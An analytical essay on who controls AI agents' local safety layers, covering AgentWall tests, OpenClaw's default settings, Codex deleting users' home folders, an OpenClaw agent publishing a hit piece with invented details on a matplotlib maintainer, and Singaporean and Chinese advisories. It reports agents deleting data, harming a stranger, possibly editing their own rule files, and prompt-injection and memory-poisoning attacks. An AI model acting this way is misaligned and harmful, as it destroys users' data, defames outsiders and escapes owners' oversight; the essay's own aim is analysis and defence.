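# Who sets the rules when an AI agent's safety layer runs on the user's own computer

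## What a local safety layer does and who can change it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or using websites. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as planning a step, taking it, observing the result and continuing until the task is done or it needs a person. Many agents now run on people's own computers, often with the same access to files and accounts as the person who started them. A local safety layer is software on the same machine that checks each action the agent proposes and allows it, blocks it or asks a person to decide. The owner of a private computer can usually rewrite or remove this layer, while the agent's maker, an employer, a parent or a government may want it to stay.

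Suppose the owner of a home computer asks an agent to clear old files out of a project. The agent lists the project's contents, concludes that one folder is left over from earlier work, and proposes the command `rm -rf` followed by the folder's name. On a Mac or Linux machine, this command deletes the folder and everything in it without moving them to the trash. If nothing checks the command before the operating system runs it, the folder is deleted immediately.

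In July 2026 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, deleted some users' home folders. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained that the GPT-5.6 model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the home folder's location, and had then deleted the real home folder by mistake (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said this most commonly happened in "full access mode", without automatic review and without a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) goes further, stating that none of the reported deletions took place behind the sandbox or an approval step. Sottiaux's statement leaves room for exceptions, and it comes from the team that investigated the reports.

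### Following one deletion through AgentWall

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a free program that checks an agent's proposed actions before they reach the machine. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. AgentWall's setup command rewrites the agent's configuration so that every tool server starts behind a proxy, which receives each call first. For OpenClaw, an agent whose owner sets every rule, a plugin does the same job. When an agent proposes to delete a folder, AgentWall receives the call and holds it.

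AgentWall then compares the call with a policy file, a plain text file in the owner's home folder. A rule can match the wording of a command, a file path, a tool name, the content of a database query or a web address, and its outcome is allow, deny or ask. According to the AgentWall documentation, the program tries deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, and treats a call that matches none of them as "ask". The default policy denies access to stored passwords and keys, allows work on files inside the project, and asks before recursive deletions, commands that need administrator rights and anything outside the project. It also caps shell commands at 30 a minute, a simple way to slow an agent stuck in a loop.

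The deletion matches an ask rule, so AgentWall shows the owner an approval prompt, which asks them to accept or refuse that one action. The prompt shows the exact command and appears either in a browser page or in the terminal. If the owner doesn't respond in the browser within 30 seconds, AgentWall treats that as a refusal. In the terminal, the owner can press a single key to allow the operation for the rest of the session. If the owner accepts, AgentWall passes the call on and the folder is deleted. Either way, AgentWall records the time, tool and decision in a log that the owner can replay afterwards.

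The same check applies when someone else prompted the action. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Suppose a file in the project contains a line telling the agent to fetch the owner's login keys. AgentWall does not scan the file, so it cannot spot the line. It checks only the resulting call, and its default policy blocks access to the folder where the keys are. However, the rules match text, so an encoded command can get past a rule that would block the plain version. The call must also pass through the proxy, and a proxy in front of the tool servers never receives commands run in a shell built into the agent.

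### What 14 tool calls can show

Aravind tested version 0.8.1 on a Mac with the default policy. A script submitted 14 test cases directly to the proxy and compared each decision with the one Aravind expected.

| Proposed call | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the project | allow | allow |
| Read a private login key | deny | deny |
| Read Amazon cloud credentials | deny | deny |
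| Delete a temporary folder, `/tmp/test` | ask | **deny** |
| Download a script and run it at once | deny | deny |
| Install software with administrator rights | ask | ask |
| Delete a whole database table | deny | deny |
| Delete rows from a database table | ask | ask |
| Write a file in the project | allow | allow |
| Change the shell's start-up file | deny | deny |
| List the contents of a folder | allow | allow |
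| Run a command built from another command's output | deny | deny |
| 35 shell commands in a minute, against a limit of 30 | deny from the 31st | deny from the 31st |
| A call that a rule added mid-session forbids | deny | deny |

Thirteen of the 14 came out as expected. The exception closely resembles the deletion on the home computer. The policy contained a rule against `rm -rf /`, which would erase the whole disk. AgentWall compared only the opening characters, so the rule also blocked the deletion of `/tmp/test`. Deny rules come first, so AgentWall never reached the rule that should have produced a prompt. Aravind calls this a problem of precision, not safety, because the folder survived. That is fair, but an owner whose harmless deletions keep being refused will eventually loosen the rule or uninstall the program, and Aravind makes much the same point about tools that ask too often.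 The default policy printed in the documentation for version 0.9.1 no longer lists the rule. Under that policy, an attempt to erase the whole disk would bring up a prompt instead of being refused outright.

The average decision took 0.198 milliseconds and the slowest took 0.745. There is little reason to doubt these figures, because comparing short pieces of text takes little computation. The delay an owner notices comes from reading the prompt.

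The test is weak evidence of safety. One person wrote the program, chose the calls and set the expected answers, so the result mainly shows that the rule engine does what its author intended. No model proposed any of the calls, nobody tried to get around the rules, and no tired user had to answer a prompt. The project advertises "92.9% enforcement accuracy", which is 13 of the 14 calls. Even if Aravind had drawn those calls at random from real use, the score would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%. Aravind leaves full agent runs, false alarms and the burden of approvals to future work.

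### Why the program cannot bind the administrator

Aravind's threat model, the list of dangers the design is meant to address, covers accidental destruction, actions outside the project, prompt injection and poor judgement by the model. It leaves out attacks on the core of the operating system, intruders who already control the machine, and "malicious users with administrative access", whom no design of this kind could guard against.

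A local safety layer consists of files on a disk and a process in memory. The administrator, meaning whoever holds the highest rights over the machine, can edit the files, stop the process, or start the agent by a route that avoids the proxy. The administrator can do the same to a second program that guards the first. This is not difficult in AgentWall, where an edit to the policy file takes effect at once, one command restores the agent's original configuration, and another deletes the logs. Aravind describes the log as tamper-evident, but it has very little value as evidence against the owner. It is still useful as a record of what an agent did, separate from the agent's own account.

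The sixth of Microsoft's long-standing *10 Immutable Laws of Security* is that a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy, because the administrator "can subvert virtually any protective measure in the operating system". Microsoft still works on that basis. In its current criteria for Windows security updates, revised in May 2026, it does not count the line between an administrator and the main Windows kernel (the core of the system) as a security boundary, and it notes that administrators can disable security features. It makes narrow exceptions, such as undertaking to stop even an attacker with administrator rights from copying out certain private keys, which Windows keeps in a separate area beneath the ordinary kernel. But protecting a secret is much easier than forcing an administrator to keep a checking program switched on.

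Someone who installs AgentWall at home wants to restrain the agent and has no reason to fight the program, so their power to change it is not a defect. It becomes a problem when another party relies on the layer, or when the agent inherits that power. AgentWall's printed default policy does not list its own policy file among the protected ones. If the agent tried to edit that file, AgentWall would normally treat the edit as work outside the project and ask for approval. But AgentWall treats whatever folder the agent is working in as the project, so if the owner starts the agent in the home folder, the policy file is inside the project. Under the printed rules, the edit would then seem to go through without approval.

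### Other places where a rule can sit

The maker can train the model itself to avoid harmful actions. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI observed that an instruction like "clean the folder" can hide a dangerous command, and that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made in the meantime. It therefore trained the model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. A subscriber cannot undo this training, but someone who runs a downloadable model can retrain it. However, training gives the model only a tendency. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article Anthropic published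 in May 2026, says that defences in the model "shape only what the agent tends to do".

The maker can also enforce rules on its own servers. The strongest models mostly run in data centres, so an agent on a home computer has to send a request there for nearly every step, and the maker can refuse it, filter it or pass it to a different model. The owner can't turn this off. These measures can also affect the owner's files. In August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, Anthropic's safety system moved the developer's session to another model before the directory was deleted, and the switch may have contributed to the deletion.

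Servers also have little information about the user's computer. In an example Anthropic gives from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. On the servers, the upload looked like any other customer's request. Anthropic put the fix on the user's computer because only software there could identify whose key it was.

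The remaining place for a safety layer is the operating system, which can enforce a sandbox or run the agent's commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. While AgentWall checks a command's wording, a sandbox limits what any command can reach, however it is worded. Cowork, for instance, lets the user share a folder in a mode that permits reading and writing but not deletion. In that mode, the agent cannot delete the home owner's folder. But a sandbox cannot distinguish sensible deletions from mistaken ones, so if it permits deletions inside the project, it permits mistaken ones too.

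### Defaults, managed settings and limits off the machine

Where a rule runs does not determine how firmly it holds. A default is the setting that applies until someone changes it. OpenAI says in its documentation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that, by default, the agent has no network access and can edit files only in the current project, and that users may loosen both restrictions. Defaults matter a great deal because many people never change them, but they do not bind anyone who objects. The best evidence of how people treat protections they can turn off comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

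A managed setting is a rule that an administrator sets and ordinary users cannot override. Anthropic lets a company's administrators list the folders that Cowork may open, using the same system that manages the company's laptops. An employee without administrator rights cannot change the list. On a private computer, the owner is also the administrator, so the managed setting is only a default that is less convenient to change than an ordinary one.

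A limit enforced on another computer holds even against an administrator of the user's machine. If a company's database server gives the agent's account read-only permission, no change on the user's laptop will let the agent delete a record. Such a limit protects only what is on the other computer, so it doesn't protect a folder on the laptop's own disk.

### Four questions

Local safety layers differ in who wrote the rules, who can undo them, what data leaves the machine, and who bears the harm.

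With AgentWall, Aravind wrote the default rules, and the owner can replace them or add ready-made ones from a public library, then undo any of these changes. With some other tools, the maker can also change the rules remotely. After the July deletions, OpenAI updated Codex so that a deletion command verifies its target before it runs, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Few owners will object to that change, but a remote update can also loosen a rule.

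AgentWall's approval page can be opened only from the computer it runs on and makes no outside connections, and the log stays on that computer's disk. But if the agent's model runs on its maker's servers, whatever the agent reads during a task may be sent there. When a local safety layer approves the reading, it also approves that possible transfer.

Harm is the hardest of the four to settle. The loss of the folder falls first on the owner. AgentWall's Apache 2.0 licence disclaims warranties and liability as far as the law allows, so an owner whose loose rule let a bad deletion through would probably have nobody to claim from. Makers of commercial agents are in a more difficult position. In a statement that appears in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, Sottiaux wrote that the deletions were "not how we want the system to behave",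 even for users who had chosen to run Codex without its safeguards. Sottiaux promised further protections, but that doesn't settle who should pay when the user had switched off the existing ones.

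## OpenClaw: an agent whose owner sets every rule

The Codex deletions of July 2026 mostly affected people who had chosen to run the agent without its protections. OpenClaw is a free agent program that people install on their own computers and talk to through ordinary messaging apps. By default, it already runs commands on that computer without approval prompts or a sandbox, though the owner can change these settings.

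In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the reporter set up an agent by naming it "Cy," giving it a "sharp and efficient" manner, choosing Claude as the model, and connecting it to WhatsApp and Telegram. Cy was soon transcribing the reporter's voice memos. An owner can also connect a model that runs on their own hardware, so no model company receives what the agent reads.

### The Gateway and its trusted operator

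OpenClaw is built around the Gateway, a program that stays running on the owner's machine. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the Gateway holds the settings, the passwords and keys, and the connections to the messaging apps. A command the model proposes can run on the Gateway's own computer, in a sandbox, or on a "node", another device the owner has paired with the Gateway.

OpenClaw is fairly strict about who can reach the agent. By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. A stranger who messages the agent receives a short code that expires after an hour, and the Gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the code.

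The strictness makes sense because the agent will do a great deal for anyone who gains access. OpenClaw's May 2026 security documentation assumes "one trusted operator boundary per gateway", meaning the owner. Anyone who can edit the settings file counts as a trusted operator. Everyone who can message an agent shares its powers, so the documentation tells people who distrust one another to run separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. It also tells owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance.

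The September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Security trust model* includes outsiders in its threat model as people who might trick the agent, coax data out of it or probe the owner's systems. The same passage notes that the agent can message anyone if the owner has given it access to a messaging channel, but it does not list the recipients among those at risk.

### The settings that matter

The `security` setting determines which commands the agent may run, and the `ask` setting determines when OpenClaw shows an approval prompt. The defaults are "full" and "off", so the agent may run any command without approval. The owner can instead allow only commands on a list or block all commands.

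When an owner turns on approval prompts, each approval covers one exact request and, where possible, the particular script file that the command will run. If OpenClaw cannot tell which script file a command will run, it refuses the command. OpenClaw warns that approvals do not cover every way a program can load more code, and it recommends a sandbox for anyone who needs a firm boundary.

The sandbox is optional too. Its standard profile uses Docker or Podman, two programs that run software in isolated containers. Commands inside the sandbox run without a network connection or administrator rights, and the system disk is read-only. While the sandbox is active, the agent cannot choose to run a command outside it. But if an owner fills in all the sandbox's settings and forgets to switch it on, commands still run directly on the owner's machine.

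The command `openclaw security audit` looks for mistakes of this sort, as well as a Gateway exposed to the network, group chats that let anyone trigger the agent, and files that other users of the computer can read. Adding `--fix` repairs a few of these problems: it restricts open group chats to approved members, restores the masking of sensitive details in logs, and tightens file permissions. The audit also flags the "full" setting, but the documentation calls that finding a warning about posture, "not proof of a bug". The `--fix` option does not turn on approval prompts or the sandbox, so an agent that could run any command without asking can still do so after the automatic repairs.

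For owners who want something much tighter, the May documentation included a "hardened baseline in 60 seconds", a block of settings to copy.

| Setting | Default, May 2026 | Default, September 2026 | Hardened baseline, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands on the owner's computer | any command | any command | none |
| Approval prompts for commands | off | off | always |
| Sandbox | off | off | not specified |
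| Connections to the Gateway | same computer only | same computer only | same computer only |

The hardened agent can hold a conversation, but it cannot run commands, work on files or schedule jobs. Its approval prompts are of little use, since there are no commands left to approve. The documentation presents this as a starting point, after which the owner selectively re-enables tools for agents they trust.

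OpenClaw also limits the agent's ability to loosen its own restrictions. The built-in tool for changing settings blocks changes to `security` and `ask`, and by default it lets the agent adjust only a few other settings. However, an agent with an unrestricted shell could normally edit the settings file directly, which is also a weakness of AgentWall's policy file.

### What changed between May and September

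The default for commands did not change. OpenClaw repeated it in September in almost the same words, and sandboxing was still off. OpenClaw 2.0, a large release, came out between the two versions, at the end of August. According to Pogorelec's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), it moved the agent's session records into a database, added shared cloud sessions and rebuilt the browser app. The headline features of a later release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), were discovery of installed skills, support for MCP Apps, and full backups. None of these changes concerns command approval.

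In May, OpenClaw's documentation described a personal assistant for a single user. By September, it listed support for "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", including group chats and multi-user operation within that boundary. Under the default settings, any teammate who can message the agent can make it run commands on the host computer without an approval prompt. Unless someone restricts it, an agent outside the sandbox can also read the transcripts of other agents on the same Gateway, including those of other users.

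That stretches the original justification, which fits one person accepting a risk to their own computer. In a team, whoever configures the Gateway accepts the risk for everybody, and colleagues who trust each other's intentions can still forward each other malicious files. OpenClaw does say that companies need to configure a stricter arrangement explicitly, and it provides a second command, `openclaw sandbox explain`, that shows where commands will actually run.

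### Why the project calls the default intentional

Both versions of the documentation describe the absence of prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). This follows a common convention in computer security that a vulnerability must let someone cross a boundary the software's developers promised to enforce. Microsoft, for example, does not treat the line between an administrator and the Windows kernel as a security boundary. OpenClaw's developers never promised that it would ask before running a command, so a command that runs without a prompt crosses no boundary.

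The project usually closes several kinds of report on this basis, unless the reporter demonstrates a real bypass:

- Reports that injected text made the agent misbehave, where the text did not also defeat a policy, a login check or the sandbox.
- Reports that assume hostile users are sharing one Gateway.
- Reports that treat the pairing of a device as a hidden second approval for each command. A paired device that runs commands without prompts is, in the May wording, "expected behavior".
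- Reports, added to the list by September, that agents on one Gateway can read each other's sessions by default.

This rule is a reasonable way to sort bug reports. The OpenClaw project concedes that nobody has solved prompt injection, and without a rule like this it would receive a report every time someone found a new sentence that fooled a model. But the rule also determines what counts as a security problem. By the project's own account, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". A count of OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, of the kind governments consult, would leave out many of these failures. The rule also doesn't settle a maker's obligations to its users, since European law has its own requirements for secure defaults.

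### The case for leaving it to the owner

An owner knows things about the machine that OpenClaw's developers cannot. A command that would be reckless on a family laptop may be harmless on a spare computer with nothing on it, where a prompt before every command would waste the owner's time. If the agent breaks something there, the owner bears the loss. People often take larger risks with their own property, and few would want developers to forbid it.

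Forcing owners to keep the prompts on would not work very well either. OpenClaw is free software, already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers by February 2026, and anyone who dislikes a built-in check can delete it and share the altered copy. This is a good argument against trying to make the prompts permanent, but a much weaker one for shipping them switched off. If they were on by default, an expert could disable them in a minute, and an owner who never opens the settings would have some protection.

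The better argument for the default is usefulness. Part of OpenClaw's appeal is that it works while its owner is asleep or at work, and an agent that needs approval has to stop until the owner returns. Dania Durnas, a writer at the firm Aikido Security whom The Shamblog quotes, says that taking away OpenClaw's dangerous abilities amounts to rebuilding ChatGPT "with extra steps", and that the program is "only useful when it's dangerous". Durnas concludes that people should not use it at all, but an enthusiast could accept the same premise and conclude that the risk is worth taking.

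The choice includes intermediate options that both readings leave out. OpenAI runs persistent agents of this kind internally with a sandbox, automatic review, monitoring and a separate identity for the agent. This setup shows that an agent can keep running under restrictions, though a company with a security team can build it more easily than someone at home can.

In each of these arguments, the person who takes the risk also bears it. In February 2026, however, an OpenClaw agent harmed someone other than its owner.

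### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which changes go into the shared code. The project had been receiving many poor contributions written with AI, and it required a human to show that they understood any new code. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement in response to a request labelled as suitable for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal, a step he considered routine.

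The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh, which he describes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent had gone through his past contributions to build a story of hypocrisy, searched the internet for his personal information, and attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition. It also presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised publicly, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

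Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code* overstates the case with the word "blackmail", because the published passages contain no threat about what would follow if Shambaugh kept refusing. The agent's post attacked his reputation. He fared better than many people would have, because he understood at once that an agent had written it, had time to draft a reply that day, and reached more than 150,000 readers with his reply. Even so, he estimated that about a quarter of commenters took the agent's side.

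### What the owner had configured

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. In an account that Shambaugh reproduces in his fourth post on The Shamblog, they said they had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran in OpenClaw on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data out of its reach. The owner switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

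The owner told the agent to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes, check for replies on a schedule, and blog frequently about its work so they could follow along without receiving messages. They supervised it only through remarks of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, the owner told it, "you should act more professional".

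The agent's character came from `SOUL.md`, a file OpenClaw gives the agent to describe who it is. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to hold strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down. Its only stated rule was "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get a model past its training.

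The file also invited the agent to revise it, as OpenClaw's standard version does. The owner could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech first appeared. The owner may have written them, or the agent may have added them after spending time on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Either way, the agent could edit the file containing the one rule about other people.

### How much of the story is certain

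The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. The statement as printed also includes "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is probably a slip for "did not", since it comes between two denials, but nobody has been able to check. In mid-February, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said that outsiders could not know whether the agent had acted alone, or even whether it was an agent.

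Shambaugh later gathered better evidence from records of the account's activity, which he analysed in a third post on The Shamblog. They show the account working at regular intervals day and night for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. A human impostor is unlikely because people need sleep, but a human could still have sent one instruction at the right moment. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent wrote the piece without direction at 75%, that its owner directed or approved it at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an agent at 5%. These are his own estimates, and he was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence both for and against his preferred explanation.

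The owner's name is still unknown. Shambaugh found a few clues to their location and background but didn't publish them, to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the owner to shut the agent down, and it stopped. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the owner deleted the virtual machine and the rented server. OpenClaw keeps session transcripts on the host's disk, so the deletion probably destroyed the best evidence of who had said what to the agent. The owner had sole control of that evidence and was the only person with an interest in losing it.

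### Would different settings have helped?

This owner knew their own needs and acted on them sensibly. The separate machine and accounts protected the owner's files and passwords, and as far as anyone knows they worked. They did not protect Shambaugh, because an agent that contributes code in public has to be able to reach the public. An agent inside OpenClaw's standard sandbox, which has no network connection, could not have published the blog post, but it also could not have done the work the owner wanted.

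Approval prompts had a better chance of stopping the attack. The Shamblog explains that the code proposal, the comments and the blog posts all went through GitHub's command-line tool, and `ask` covers actions of that kind. If `ask` had been set to "always", OpenClaw would have asked a person for approval before the attack was published. The owner has not said how `ask` was set, but an agent that worked through three nights cannot have been waiting for approval at each step. And someone who tells an agent not to ask would very likely have switched the prompts off, or accepted them without reading.

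The incident is therefore weak evidence against the default, since a person who can build a virtual machine for an agent can also find a setting. It is stronger evidence against leaving the whole decision to owners, because this owner could have prevented the attack with almost no effort but had little reason to. The owner kept the agent running for six days after the attack was published and has not explained why.

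Nobody else could easily step in. Shambaugh points out in The Shamblog that no central company runs these agents or can shut them down. Each model's maker saw only part of the work, and an owner who runs a downloaded model avoids even that scrutiny. GitHub could have suspended the account. Legal action against the owner might be possible, but only once somebody knows who the owner is. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, Shambaugh says it is impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent is running on. He wants rules for identifying agents, tracing them to their owners and holding those owners liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

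### When only the owner loses

*Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers deliberately tried to make agents misbehave, describes an agent that damaged its own owner's set-up. The agent was caught up in a dispute about confidentiality and had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client entirely. The July deletions by Codex followed the same pattern outside a test.

In those cases, the person who suffers the loss can also change the rules. An owner whose email client breaks will notice, can stop the agent immediately, and has good reason to add a prompt or a missing tool before restarting it. If an owner understands the risk and decides that the convenience is worth an occasional lost folder, others can respect that choice.

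Shambaugh had agreed to nothing and had no setting to change. He did not know whose agent it was, so he could not tell its owner to stop it until the owner chose to come forward. The harm to him did not make the agent less useful to the person running it, and by his own reading the uproar made the experiment more interesting to watch. In the same red-teaming study, agents passed libellous claims to one another, so such harm does not depend on one oddly written personality file. An owner's freedom to risk their own files is a fair reason to let them turn off the prompts that guard those files, but it does not entitle them to publish accusations about a named stranger through an agent that nobody can trace.

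## How governments responded to OpenClaw

Governments began warning people about OpenClaw roughly three months after its release in November 2025. The Dutch data protection authority issued a warning on 12 February 2026, several Chinese agencies followed in March, and Singapore published longer advice in May. Most of this advice is meant to protect owners and employers from their own agents, and it does much less to protect outsiders like Shambaugh.

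The most detailed response is *Case Study* (2026), published on 14 May by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's regulator for telecommunications and media. The study draws on the experience of other government agencies and of companies that had experimented with OpenClaw, including Microsoft, Tencent and Grab.

### The risks Singapore listed

OpenClaw began as a hobby project and reached the public without extensive security testing. By late April 2026, the tracking service OpenCVE listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to it. More than 100 were rated "high" severity and more than 10 "critical", the level at which a stranger could easily take over the whole system remotely without logging in. The count includes vulnerabilities that had since been fixed. IMDA notes that the project had fixed many, though new ones kept appearing.

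The other risks come more from how OpenClaw works. The agent has the same permissions as the account that installs it, so it can read any file that account can read, including stored passwords and keys, unless the owner turns on the sandbox. It may take instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel. It also sends messages, files and emails to the company that runs its model, often without the owner noticing.

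Owners can extend the agent with "skills", files that teach it a particular task. On 1 February 2026, the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a public marketplace, and by 16 February it had found 824. Some skills that posed as YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers installed a program that steals data from Apple computers.

The last risk is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in the agent's long-term memory. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another to export any such collection to an external backup. Each looks harmless by itself, but together they cause the agent to send the data to the attacker the next time it writes a financial report.

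A fully updated copy of OpenClaw with no known vulnerabilities would still carry most of the risks IMDA describes, because reading the owner's files, sending them to a model and remembering instructions are all part of how it normally works.

### A choice the owner has to know about

IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, but asks that accepting the risk be "an intentional decision, and not the result of default configurations that were overlooked". The OpenClaw project also calls its missing approval prompts intentional, but the project made that choice, and an owner who has never opened the settings has not made the decision IMDA asks for.

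An owner makes a deliberate decision only if they know that the agent runs commands without approval, understand what that puts at risk, and still prefer it. The maker could prompt that decision by asking during installation whether the agent should need approval. IMDA instead tells users to review and tighten the settings, and it asks nothing of the maker. This relies on the same people who overlooked the settings, and few of them will read a government case study. Many people would click through an installation question too, but they would all at least see it.

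Even a user's fully deliberate choice does not protect other people, as the attack on Shambaugh showed. The risks IMDA mentions for individual users include financial loss and embarrassment, which fall mainly on the users themselves.

### Controls the agent cannot reach

IMDA also recommends "control-plane separation", which means keeping the part of a system that sets and enforces the rules apart from the part that does the work. The agent's kill switch, logs and limits on outgoing network traffic should sit in a separate layer that the agent cannot reach or change. Otherwise, a misbehaving agent could remove the controls meant to stop it.

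OpenClaw's own approval setting fails this test by default, because an agent with an unrestricted shell can normally edit the settings file. A virtual machine comes much closer to passing. The owner can shut it down, set its network rules and copy out its logs from the real computer. The agent inside cannot change any of this unless it escapes or obtains a password for the real computer.

IMDA warns that Docker containers and virtual machines may not isolate an agent well enough on their own, because containers share the host's kernel. That reason applies to containers, which OpenClaw's standard sandbox uses, but not to virtual machines, which run their own kernels. The warning is still sensible for both, since an isolated agent with the owner's passwords and an open internet connection can do a lot of damage through online accounts.

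For this reason, the case study recommends sending the agent's outgoing traffic through a proxy that decides which services it may contact. A proxy can also keep the agent from ever holding a real password or key:

1. The agent sends a request containing a placeholder instead of the key.
2. The proxy checks that the agent is allowed to contact that service.
3. It replaces the placeholder with the real key, which it takes from a secure store, and forwards the request.

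If a malicious web page causes the agent to reveal its keys, the attacker gets only placeholders. The page could still cause the agent to misuse a service that the proxy permits, so IMDA also wants each key to be narrow in scope and short-lived.

These measures separate the controls from the agent but leave the computer's owner in charge of them. A company's IT department can stop employees from tampering with the proxy, but an owner at home can switch it off, as with any local safety layer.

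### How much of this a private person can do

Two weeks after the case study, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which has separate lists of advice for individuals and organisations. The last column below is a rough estimate of what each measure would take to carry out at home.

| Measure | On the list for individuals? | What it takes at home |
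|---|---|---|
| Keep OpenClaw off devices with sensitive data | yes | a spare computer or a rented server |
| Run it without administrator rights | yes | a new user account |
| Install only skills from trusted, verifiable sources | yes | some ability to judge code and publishers |
| Require approval for high-stakes actions | yes | a changed setting, then patience with the prompts |
| Replace passwords and keys regularly | yes | occasional work on each account |
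| Send outgoing traffic through a proxy | no | a second system to build and maintain |
| Keep logs where a restart won't erase them | no | a changed setting |
| Test the controls by attempting forbidden actions | no | an hour or so |
| Rebuild from a clean copy after a break-in | no | a backup made in advance |

CSA mostly doesn't ask individuals to take difficult measures, but it also leaves out some easy ones. One is moving OpenClaw's log, which by default goes to a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart. Keeping the log would help an owner work out what went wrong. Another is testing the agent. IMDA suggests asking it to "clean up the folder" and checking that it pauses, shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. On a new installation, the model might ask first, but no setting forces it to.

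More seriously, IMDA's advice rules out much of what people want OpenClaw for. It tells individuals to avoid using it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and warns against leaving it unsupervised for long, especially if it can run commands. A hobbyist with a spare computer could easily follow nearly all of this. But most people's email contains bank letters, medical appointments and password-reset links, so an owner who followed the advice strictly couldn't let OpenClaw read their email. They also shouldn't leave it working overnight.

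### Whether Singapore's advice binds anyone

IMDA offers the measures in its case study as practices that users "can consider adopting", with no penalties or inspections. The case study applies Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, which is also guidance. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes the framework as recommending measures to organisations while emphasising that humans are ultimately accountable. Singapore's general guide to securing AI systems, CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), likewise describes its controls as ones that system owners "may consider".

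IMDA applies the framework under four headings. The only measure under one of them, "Enable end user responsibility", is training and guidance for employees, rather than a set of duties for the person running the agent. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home has no employer to train them. They are accountable in the general sense that a human always is, but the case study does not explain what they would owe to a person their agent harmed.

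Voluntary advice can still put pressure on companies. MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) interprets the case study as a sign of what regulators will expect, and a company that ignored the case study might later struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. Other governments have also focused on organisations. The cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand addressed their joint guidance on agents to government, critical infrastructure and industry, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

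### China: advice at home, restrictions at work

On 11 March 2026, the vulnerability database of China's industry ministry issued "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) gives the full text. The list advises people who use OpenClaw as a personal assistant to give it access only to the folders it needs, and to forbid dangerous commands or confirm them a second time. It advises all users to keep detailed logging on and to refuse any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a shell script or enter a password. A malicious skill could avoid making any of these three requests, but an ordinary owner can apply the rule about skills much more easily than IMDA's advice to check a skill's code and origin.

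Later that month, China's national cyber emergency centre and an industry association advised ordinary users to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in a container, and to keep it off their everyday work computers. According to CGTN (2026), they also advised cloud providers to assess and strengthen the security of the servers they rent out.

The authorities were firmer about workplaces. The ministry told offices to bar unapproved OpenClaw agents from internal networks. The central government also warned state enterprises and agencies not to install the program on office computers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The headline calls this a ban, but the article describes a warning. The warning is addressed to employers, who can remove a program from their own computers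 and discipline staff who reinstall it.

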